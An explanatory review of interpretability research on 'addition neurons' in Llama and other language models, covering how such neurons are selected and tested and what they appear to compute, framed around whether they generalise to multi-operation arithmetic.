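# Do neurons tied to one capability generalise to compositional arithmetic in language models?

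## What is an addition neuron, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Arithmetic is a common test case because every problem has one right answer and researchers can generate unlimited problems. When a language model answers a prompt such as "226 + 68 =", a small share of its internal elements, called neurons, accounts for most of its success. Researchers call the neurons that matter for sums "addition neurons". Nearly all the evidence about them comes from prompts with two numbers, so it is unclear whether the same neurons still do the adding when addition is one step in a longer expression.

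### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most neuron-level studies of arithmetic use Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download. In these models, each whole number up to about 1,000 is a single token, so "226 + 68 =" is four tokens and the correct answer, 294, is one more.

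Most current language models are transformers, networks that stack many layers of the same design. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then reads from these vectors and adds its own result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream.

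Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from one token position to another, for instance from "226" forward to "=". Its feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last token position, here "=", into its prediction. One run through all the layers is called a pass and produces one token.

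The output of an MLP at one position is a weighted sum over its neurons:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The activation of neuron i, written aᵢ, changes with the prompt, while its output vector, vᵢ, is fixed after training. The neuron adds the product aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, so its contribution always lies along vᵢ, with a size that depends on aᵢ and a direction that reverses when aᵢ is negative. In Llama, the activation is itself a product, SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where h is the incoming vector, g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*). A neuron can therefore respond to one operand through g and to the other through u.

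To say what a neuron does, we need both its activation, which shows when and how strongly it contributes, and its output vector, which shows the direction of that contribution.

### How a neuron gets its label

An addition neuron is a neuron that researchers have selected because it matters on addition prompts. They write a set of these prompts, score neurons by how much they matter on them, and keep the ones above a cut-off. The same method works for other abilities. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) mentions searches for neurons tied to truthfulness, repetition and safety. A capability neuron is any neuron selected this way, whatever the ability. The label depends on the prompts as well as the neuron, because nothing in the architecture assigns a neuron to addition.

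Feucht and colleagues' results show how much the choice of prompts affects which neurons are found. They ran the same procedure with each type of prompt on layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. They found 28 neurons using prompts of the form "a + b =", 26 using questions about clock times, 16 using questions about months ("what is six months after August?"), and 15 using questions about weekdays. Except for one neuron in the clock list, every neuron on the shorter lists was also among the 28. If the researchers had started with weekdays, they would have found 15 "weekday neurons" and missed 13 of the neurons they now call addition neurons.

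An "addition neuron" may also serve other operations. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, selected neurons separately for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using only two-number prompts that the model answered correctly. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so more than half of the important "addition" neurons also mattered for some other operator. They selected 200 neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama3-8B, or 3,200 in all, far more than the 28 selected in one layer of a closely related model. Anyone asking whether "the addition neurons" generalise therefore has to specify which set they mean.

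Even with similar prompts, the list of addition neurons depends on the score used to rank them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ranked the layer-18 neurons by a measure of influence that takes less compute, and their top 40 for addition contained 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28. Their main experiment, which specified no task in advance, searched ten million prompts for neurons that repeatedly mattered together and labelled each group afterwards. One group of eight neurons was labelled "addition", but in one of its example prompts the model completes "43 active cases (40 at the border and" with "three", which most people would call subtraction. A group of 42 "multiplication" neurons also supports division and converting kilometres to miles.

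Related work on connections between components, rather than neurons, suggests the same conclusion. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) selected the most important connections separately for several variants of one task. The average overlap between two variants, as a share of all connections selected for either, was between 0.30 and 0.66.

### Addition as one step among several

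In the expression 3 + 4 × 5, the numbers are operands and the signs + and × are operators. By the usual rule of precedence, multiplication comes before addition, so 4 × 5 gives an intermediate result of 20, and 3 + 20 gives 23. Working from left to right instead gives 35. Small changes to the expression alter what the addition step has to do.

| Expression | What the addition step adds | What happens to the sum | Answer |
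|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 3 and 4 | It is the answer | 7 |
| 3 + 4 + 5 | 3 and 4, then 7 and 5 | The first sum goes into a second addition | 12 |
| 3 + 4 × 5 | 3 and 20 | It is the answer | 23 |
| (3 + 4) × 5 | 3 and 4 | It goes into a multiplication | 35 |

The smallest extension is 3 + 4 + 5, which only repeats addition. The grouping makes no difference, and a model could add all three numbers at once without ever computing 7. Expressions that mix addition and multiplication require more. In 3 + 4 × 5, one of the two numbers to add, 20, isn't in the prompt, so the model has to compute it before any neuron can add it to 3. In (3 + 4) × 5, both numbers to add are in the prompt, but their sum isn't the final answer, so a neuron that pushes the model towards outputting "7" makes a mistake more likely.

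Mixed expressions, such as 3 + 4 × 5, are hard for small models in one pass. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2-3B on 8,547 prompts with two operators and single-digit operands, some with parentheses. The model answered 4,401 correctly, just over half. The researchers then used those 4,401 prompts to study the model's layers and attention, and to train probes (small models that read a quantity from activations). They did not single out neurons.

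### Three things "generalise" can mean

Suppose a researcher has a set of addition neurons from two-number prompts and now gives the model 3 + 4 × 5. "The neurons generalise" could be any of three claims:

- **Active:** the neurons have substantial activations on the new expression.
- **Needed:** the model's answer gets worse when the researcher removes their contribution.
- **Same job:** they respond to the two quantities that the expression really adds, and push the model towards that sum.

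Activity is the easiest sign of generalisation to observe, but the weakest evidence for it. A hypothetical neuron might be active when one operand ends in 3 and the other in 4, and its output vector might raise the probability of numbers ending in 7. This helps on "3 + 4 =". On "3 + 4 × 5 =", the 3 and the 4 are still in the prompt, so the neuron may well be just as active, but it would now promote 7, 17 and 27 when the answer is 23. It would be active without helping, because multiplication takes precedence and 3 + 4 is not part of the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues found many real neurons that respond to simple numerical patterns. One in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes answers in that range.

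The usual way to test whether a neuron is needed is ablation, which replaces its activation with zero or with an average. When Feucht and colleagues set their 28 neurons to zero, accuracy on two-number additions fell from 95% to 24%. Often, though, a group of neurons is needed even when no single member is. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six broke the prediction, while removing any one changed almost nothing. A neuron can therefore do its old job on a new expression even if ablating it there has little effect, because other neurons compensate.

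Showing that a neuron is needed in several formats also doesn't show that it does the same job in each. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested need and job separately on two-number problems written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. A shared set of neurons was necessary in all three formats, but only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B fell into exactly the same categories of numerical pattern in each. Exact agreement is a strict standard because one neuron can belong to several categories, and the partial overlap was much higher.

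Comparing lists of selected units is also inconclusive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, under one selection method, the components selected for a Boolean logic task and for a task about indirect objects in sentences were identical in Gemma-2 models, so an identical list need not mean that the components do the same job in both tasks. Conversely, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), text-copying inputs from four frequency bands gave circuits with different connections, but those connections worked nearly as well on the other bands. Neither study looked at individual neurons, but the same caution applies to lists of neurons.

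### Compositional generalisation

Compositional generalisation is a system's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts by applying what it learned about the parts. Researchers have used the term loosely, and *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) splits it into five properties that can be tested separately. Three of them are directly relevant to expressions with several operations.

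*Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. A systematic model that can compute 3 + 4 and 4 × 5 should also be able to compute 3 + 4 × 5. *Productivity* is the ability to handle inputs longer than those in the training data, such as sums of six numbers after training on sums of two. *Localism* concerns how parts are combined. In a local scheme, the value of the whole depends only on the values of its immediate parts, however those values were computed. In an example from Hupkes and colleagues, 14 − (2 + 3) has the same value when 5 replaces the part in parentheses.

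Their fourth property, substitutivity, means that replacing an expression with a synonym, such as "3 + 4" with "three plus four", doesn't change the meaning. This concerns the form of a sum rather than its structure. The fifth, overgeneralisation, means applying a rule to an exception, as when a learner says "goed" for "went", and ordinary arithmetic has no such exceptions.

Localism gives the "same job" claim a concrete test. If a neuron does the same job in 3 + 4 × 5 as in a plain sum, its contribution at the point where the addition happens should resemble its contribution on "3 + 20 =". If it instead resembles its contribution on "3 + 4 =", the neuron is responding to the digits in the prompt. However, it is uncertain where the addition happens. Most neuron studies look only at the last token position, but a model could compute 4 × 5 at the position of the "5", before it reaches the "=".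 Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses groups of neurons that work across several positions.

These definitions are harder to apply to pretrained models. Hupkes and colleagues define "new" relative to the training data, and they trained their networks on an artificial task so that they knew what the data contained. Llama's training text almost certainly includes many expressions with several operators, so a correct 23 might come from recombining parts or from familiarity with similar problems. For such a model, an expression can be new relative to the prompts used to select the neurons, but that is a weaker kind of novelty. Small networks trained from scratch on a known dataset avoid this problem. The network in *Assign and Add* (2026) was trained on sequences such as b = 17 and 14 + b = 31, then tested on the unseen ordering b + 14. It scored 99.6% on such cases, which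 is clear evidence of systematicity on a narrow task. Researchers still dispute whether neural networks are systematic in general. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports that a network Lake and Baroni presented in 2023 fails by their own criteria, and that slight changes to its training data can make such models plainly unsystematic.

All of Hupkes and colleagues' tests measure behaviour, so they don't establish whether a model's addition neurons generalise. A model might answer mixed expressions correctly using neurons that play no part in two-number sums. Or its addition neurons might add correctly inside 3 + 4 × 5 while the model gives the wrong answer because it multiplied incorrectly.

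### Which models the evidence covers

The neuron-level evidence concerns answers that a model gives in one pass, with no written working. It comes mainly from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, though Nikankin and colleagues studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Feucht and colleagues warn that the mechanism they describe may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B.

We can infer little from this about how well current frontier models calculate, since they can write out intermediate steps or run code. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025, since superseded, on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code and usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Most errors came from misaligned digits or faulty carries over long answers,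 which researchers cannot observe when they study only sums with single-token answers.

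## How do researchers find the neurons tied to addition?

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, nearly 460,000 in all, so researchers narrow the search before they score individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues first measured the importance of whole MLP layers and attention heads, then trained probes to read the answer from the residual stream. The probes were accurate only at the last token position from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers looked for neurons there.

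The main procedures for choosing neurons within that region use different kinds of evidence. Fisher scores use activations alone. Activation patching measures a neuron's effect on the answer, and attribution patching estimates the same effect with less compute. Distributed alignment search finds the part of the residual stream that holds the sum, and researchers then look for neurons that write to it.

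### Fisher score: does the activation separate the digits?

The Fisher score needs only a record of activations. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, ran 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, none with a carry, through several models including Llama 3 8B. They sorted the prompts into classes by the two digits in one position. For the units position, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the class "7 and 1". If a neuron helps to add the units digits, its activation should be similar within a class and different between classes. The score for neuron i is

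F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of prompts in class c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and μ is its overall mean. Suppose two classes of equal size have mean activations of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 2. The overall mean is 2, so each class mean is 1 away from it, and F = 1/2 = 0.5. The digit pair then accounts for one third of the variation in the neuron's activation.

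Baeumel and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and, for each digit position, used the one that worked best in a later patching test. For addition in Llama 3 8B, these were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds. With these thresholds, an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each relevant layer belonged to the set for one of the three digit positions.

A high Fisher score shows that a neuron carries information about the digits, but the model may not use that information. The score would be just as high if no later layer used the neuron's output. The researchers acknowledge that gradient-based methods may pick out more precise sets of neurons. They also call their sets "sufficient", but they tested this by having a simple classifier identify the digit pair from the selected neurons' activations, not by checking whether the model could still add with only those neurons.

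### Activation patching: does the answer change?

Activation patching changes one neuron and records what happens to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues use the following steps:

1. Run the model on a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the neuron's activation. This second prompt is the counterfactual.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, "226 − 68 =", but replace the neuron's activation with the stored one.
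3. Compare the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, with their probabilities in an ordinary run on the original prompt.

The score is usually called the indirect effect:

IE = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the same probability after it, r is the right answer to the original prompt, and r′ is the counterfactual answer. Suppose the patch lowers the probability of r from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of r′ from 0.05 to 0.10. The first term is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 1, and the second is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1. The indirect effect is their average, 1.0.

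The first term divides by the probability before the patch and the second by the probability after it, so doubling the probability of r′ counts the same as halving the probability of r. A neuron with no influence scores 0, and the score has no upper limit. Because the formula uses relative changes, a small change in a tiny probability can dominate the score. If the probability of r′ rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the first term is 9, even though the model still almost never gives that answer. This may not matter much in practice, because Nikankin and colleagues found that the most important components stayed the same when they used logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

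The counterfactual also affects which neurons score highly. Replacing "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =" changes the operator as well as both numbers, so a neuron that carries information about the minus sign could have a large effect even if it carries none about 226 or 68. To find neurons that respond only to the numbers, a researcher would need to keep the operator the same.

The main drawback of patching is that it takes a lot of compute, because each neuron needs its own run on each prompt. Patching every neuron in 16 layers on 100 prompts takes about 23 million runs for a single operator.

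### Attribution patching: a cheaper estimate

Attribution patching replaces those separate runs with a gradient. The gradient of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives this rate for every neuron at once. The estimate is

IE ≈ (counterfactual activation − original activation) × gradient

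If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × (−0.4) = 0.6. This assumes that the effect changes linearly as the activation goes from 2.0 to 0.5. If the true relationship is curved, exact patching gives a different number.

Naganna and colleagues combined the two methods by choosing 2,000 candidates per layer with attribution patching, measuring those with exact patching, and keeping the best 200. This cuts the number of exact measurements to about a seventh, but it misses any neuron that the estimate wrongly ranks below 2,000th. In the first stage, they ranked neurons by their average effect plus one standard deviation across prompts. They say this favours large and consistent effects, but adding the standard deviation favours neurons whose effects vary.

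### Distributed alignment search: does the neuron write to the right place?

Feucht and colleagues started from the residual stream instead of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers. They looked for a subspace, a small set of directions in the space of these vectors, that encodes the sum.

Distributed alignment search finds the subspace by training. Take "30 + 12 =" as the original prompt and "6 + 8 =" as the counterfactual. The procedure replaces only the part of the original vector that lies in the subspace:

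new vector = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

Here h and h′ are the vectors from the original and counterfactual runs, and the columns of R are the subspace's directions. Training adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, until the model answers 14 to "30 + 12 =". After training on 3,584 pairs of addition prompts, a subspace of 16 directions just after layer 18's MLP produced the expected answer on 96.6% of test pairs.

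The researchers then gave each layer-18 neuron a write score, which is the length of the part of its output vector inside the subspace divided by the vector's full length. A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to the subspace, and a random vector would score about 0.06. They set the cut-off at 0.4 "by eye" from the distribution of scores, and 28 neurons passed.

The write score does not measure how active a neuron is. A neuron that points in the right direction would pass even if it were almost never active, and a very active neuron that writes mostly elsewhere would fail even if it added a large amount to the subspace. The method also requires researchers to decide in advance that the model represents the sum at that point. For a mixed expression such as 3 + 4 × 5, they would have to specify whether they were looking for 20, 23 or something else.

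### Testing the whole set

All these procedures score neurons one at a time, so researchers need further tests to find out what the selected neurons do together. They ablate the whole set to test whether it is necessary for addition. To test whether the set is sufficient, they keep it, ablate the other neurons and check whether the model can still add.

The 28 neurons largely pass both tests. When Feucht and colleagues ablated all the other neurons in layer 18, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large operands, which suggests that the cut-off excluded some useful neurons. The 28 neurons can therefore do most of layer 18's work in addition, but the test doesn't show that they can add without the rest of the model. The other 31 layers were still working normally, including the attention heads that bring the operands to the "=" position. The 28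 neurons aren't strictly necessary either, since accuracy without them is still 24%, far above the 0.5% expected by chance.

Nikankin and colleagues ablated neurons across all the middle and late layers, replacing each activation with its average. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the selected set preserves:

faithfulness = (set only − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

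Each quantity in this formula is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. With 200 neurons per layer, faithfulness was high. But this measure can miss mistakes. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, the model would answer wrongly but the ratio would still be 0.95.

Both tests need controls. Naganna and colleagues repeated theirs with random sets of neurons of the same size, and removing a random set had little effect. In a sufficiency test, any set of neurons will seem sufficient if the tested layers contribute nothing on a particular prompt. Shilov and colleagues therefore added a third test, where they ablated nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers and checked that the prediction changed.

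### Why the sets differ so much in size

All the figures below come from Llama 3 or 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, which have the same number of neurons per layer.

| Study | How it selects addition neurons | Layers | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Write score above 0.4 | Layer 18 | 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Largest indirect effects | 16 middle and late layers | 200 per layer (about 1.5%) |
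| Baeumel and colleagues | Fisher score above 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the digit | Middle and late layers | About 60% per layer |

Much of the gap comes from what each study looked for. Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish pairs of digits. Many neurons may do that, because the model has already copied information about both operands to the last token position. Nikankin and colleagues looked for neurons that change the probability of the right answer, which is a stricter requirement. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in one layer that write the sum itself, which excludes neurons that only prepare information for later layers.

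The choice of cut-off also affects which neurons count as addition neurons, because every score is continuous and none of the three studies reports a natural gap between addition neurons and the rest. Nikankin and colleagues took 200 neurons from every layer, regardless of how much each layer contributes. A Fisher threshold of 0.5 includes neurons whose activation depends mostly on things other than the digit pair.

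The largest set contains most of a layer, which makes it a poor starting point for asking whether addition neurons generalise, because many of its neurons would be active on almost any expression with numbers in it. It may still suit the question Baeumel and colleagues were asking, which was whether different neurons handle different digits. Patching the hundreds-digit neurons mainly changed the hundreds digit of the answer.

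The choice of method also affects what researchers conclude about sharing between operators. When Nikankin and colleagues compared the neuron sets for any two operators, an average of 54% of the neurons in the combined sets belonged to both. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons for addition with the 100 highest for subtraction, and on average 9% to 20% were the same, depending on the digit position. The second result suggests much less sharing, but the two don't directly contradict each other because the lists differ in length as well as method.

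### Searching without choosing a task

In all these studies, researchers chose addition in advance and wrote prompts for it. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B without specifying a task, so they needed a score that works on any prompt.

The researchers scored each neuron by taking the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. This equals the size of the attribution-patching estimate when the replacement activation is zero, so it requires no counterfactual prompt. The 40 top-scoring neurons for addition included 17 of the 28 on Feucht and colleagues' list, whereas 40 neurons chosen at random would usually include none. Recovery was higher for the shorter lists, reaching 14 of 15 for weekdays, partly because a shorter list fits more easily in the top 40. The 11 missing addition neurons aren't necessarily errors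 by either method, since this score depends on how active a neuron is and Feucht and colleagues' score depends only on where it writes.

The ten million prompts for the full search came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, with some smaller collections. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked two neurons if they appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into groups, which the researchers call communities. They tested communities of up to 128 neurons on another ten million prompts, using the necessity and sufficiency tests and the check on whole layers.

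For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 3.3% when a single community had to account for twelve or more layers. In a smaller experiment, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, while communities with shuffled members covered 2.9%. The real communities did much better than chance, but they left about nine in ten prompts unexplained.

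In the same experiment, scores based on activations without gradients led to communities that covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. This result is a reason for caution about selecting neurons by activation alone, but it doesn't directly test the Fisher score, which also uses information about which digits each prompt contains.

The addition community has eight neurons across layers 18 and 19, far fewer than the set of 28 in layer 18 alone. The search method may partly explain the difference. It counts only five neurons per layer on any prompt, so it could easily split up or miss a mechanism that uses dozens of neurons in one layer at once. The researchers also caution that a small group of neurons may support a behaviour even if the search finds no community for it.

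### Are neurons the right unit?

These searches are useful only if individual neurons are sensible units to select. Many researchers have doubted this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they have trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret.

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons do about as well. Their main test was whether a model prefers the grammatical verb, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents". They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that preserved this preference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Removing those 200 almost eliminated the preference.

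Two choices made neurons look worse in earlier work. First, many comparisons used the MLP's output, which is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Selecting individual activations instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. The second choice was the scoring method. Integrated gradients, a common one, averages the gradient at several points between the counterfactual activation and the original one. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger sets than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues removed this difference with RelP, which treats the model's curved functions as straight lines on each prompt and needs only one backward pass.

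The figure of 200 is for a choice between two verb forms and may not apply to addition, where the model has to pick one number out of hundreds. Another of their experiments is closer to arithmetic with several operations. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Among 257 influential neurons, they identified a small group associated with Texas. When they suppressed that group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Small groups of neurons can therefore carry the intermediate result of a two-step question about facts, so it is reasonable to look for neurons that carry the 20 in 3 + 4 × 5.

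### Components that make arithmetic worse

A component can also affect arithmetic by interfering with it. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads, rather than neurons, whose removal improves performance. They ablated each head individually on 2,000 arithmetic problems, selected the ten most promising, and tried every combination of up to three of them. On 1,000 different problems, removing the best combination raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3, from 68.0% to 74.3% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 89.5% to 90.9% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

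If some neurons interfere in the same way, the score used determines whether they end up on a list of addition neurons. A neuron that suppresses the right answer has a negative indirect effect, so a ranking from highest to lowest puts it near the bottom. Shilov and colleagues' score ignores the sign, so it can rank a harmful neuron as highly as a helpful one. Neither score explains why a neuron helps or harms. Nguyen and colleagues likewise note that ablation measures the effect of removing a head, not what the head was computing.

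## What do these neurons compute when a model adds two numbers?

Researchers broadly agree on where in a model two numbers are added, but they give different accounts of what the neurons compute. In one account, the neurons act as a collection of simple numerical rules. In another, they add angles on circles, and in a third, they form separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. These differences matter for longer expressions because each account implies something different about what a neuron responds to.

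### Where the answer appears

Early evidence came from experiments on whole layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". They then replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output from a different question. The replacements with the largest effects were in the first MLP at the operands' positions, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token position. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where late MLPs turn them into an answer.

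To check this, the researchers patched between sums with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a layer that carries the operands should still have an effect, because the operands differ, but patching one that carries only the result should have almost none. The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the pattern across attention layers hardly changed. The late MLPs' share was also only 8.7% when GPT-J just had to retrieve a number from the prompt, so they do more than output numbers.

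Later studies of Llama 3 8B locate the steps of addition more precisely. Nikankin and colleagues found an attention head in layer 15 that copies the second operand to the "=" position and one in layer 16 that copies the first. In a separate patching experiment, Baeumel and colleagues found that the operands arrive in the same two layers. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues could isolate the sum just after layer 18's MLP. The central step of the addition therefore seems to take only a few layers.

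### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied whether Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add by following a general algorithm or by recalling memorised answers. They concluded that the models do something in between, using a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it.

They began by plotting each important neuron's activation against the two operands. From these plots, they drew up a list of heuristic types:

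- **Range:** an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 240 to 270.
- **Modulo:** an operand or the result leaves a given remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Pattern:** an operand or the result has particular digits in particular places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** the two operands are equal.
- **Multi-result:** the neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers. This type applies only to division.

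A program then matched neurons to types. To test whether a neuron responds to results ending in 4, for example, it compares the prompts whose results end in 4 with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron scores highest. If the two sets overlap by at least 60%, the program gives the neuron that label. The score is the neuron's activation for operand patterns, and for result patterns it is the activation multiplied by how much the neuron's output vector promotes the right answer. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator received at least one label.

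One addition neuron in layer 31 has its strongest effect when the result is between about 240 and 300, and the numbers it promotes most are 254, 255 and 253. The researchers call this a direct heuristic because the promoted answers match the input pattern. A neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nine of the ten numbers it promotes most end in 2, such as 542 and 792, but the sum of two such operands ends in 4 or 9. The researchers call neurons that respond to operands in this way indirect heuristics and suggest that later layers use their output.

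Two ablation experiments support the account. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons of a given heuristic type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts that fitted the heuristic, and by less on prompts that didn't. In the second, they took a single prompt, identified the heuristics its operands and result satisfied, and removed the best-matching neurons. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they examined.

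Their explanation of the model's mistakes is less complete. Wrongly answered prompts matched more heuristic neurons on average than correctly answered ones, so the number of matching heuristics doesn't predict success. The researchers had expected fewer matches. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the wrongly answered prompts.

On average, the neuron sets for two of the four operators share about 70% of their neurons. The reported average overlap of 54% is lower because it is a share of the two sets combined. Each set has 3,200 neurons, so an overlap of 54% means that two operators share about 2,240. Nikankin and colleagues also report that about 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, which can't be right if two sets share 70%. The 45% seems to be the part of the combined sets that two operators don't share.

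### How weak patterns can pick out one answer

When a model computes 226 + 68 = 294, for example, three groups of neurons might respond: one that promotes results from 280 to 310, one that promotes results with a 9 in the tens place, and one that promotes results ending in 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, these patterns match 31, 100 and 100 numbers respectively, but only 294 matches all three.

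If each group adds 2 to the logit of every number it promotes, the totals are:

| Candidate | 280 to 310 | 9 in the tens place | Ends in 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 295 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 284 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 194 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer, 294, ranks first, but its probability is only 11% if all 1,000 numbers otherwise have equal scores. This is because 20 other numbers fit two of the patterns and another 188 fit one. If each group adds 5 instead of 2, the probability rises to 87%. This is why the explanation requires many neurons for each pattern, and why removing one type of heuristic often leaves the answer unchanged.

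The example also leaves out the hardest step, which is how the neuron gets the last digit right. A neuron that promotes numbers ending in 4 has to become active for 226 + 68 and 31 + 53 but not for 226 + 69, and the heuristic label only describes this behaviour.

### Adding angles on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by examining how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and examined GPT-J in most detail.

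They propose that the vector for a number a has the form

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosine and sine for each period T place the number on a circle, and adding T to the number moves it one full turn. On the circle with period 10, 7, 17 and 27 share a position. The first entry, a, increases steadily, which stretches the circles into a helix. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to the model's activations, turns these nine quantities into a vector in the residual stream.

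With this representation, a model can add numbers by adding their angles, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. For 38 + 47:

- On the circle with period 10, 38 is at 288° and 47 is at 252°. The total is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5.
- On the circle with period 100, 38 is at 136.8° and 47 is at 169.2°. The total is 306°, which is the position of 85.

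The circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. A small error could therefore turn 85 into 84 or 86. The shorter period gives the last digit, and the longer one narrows down which of 5, 15, 25 and so on is right. GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The researchers tested whether failed carrying explained these errors and found no evidence that it did.

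To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first operand and replaced that operand's vector with the fitted helix for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the original vector. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

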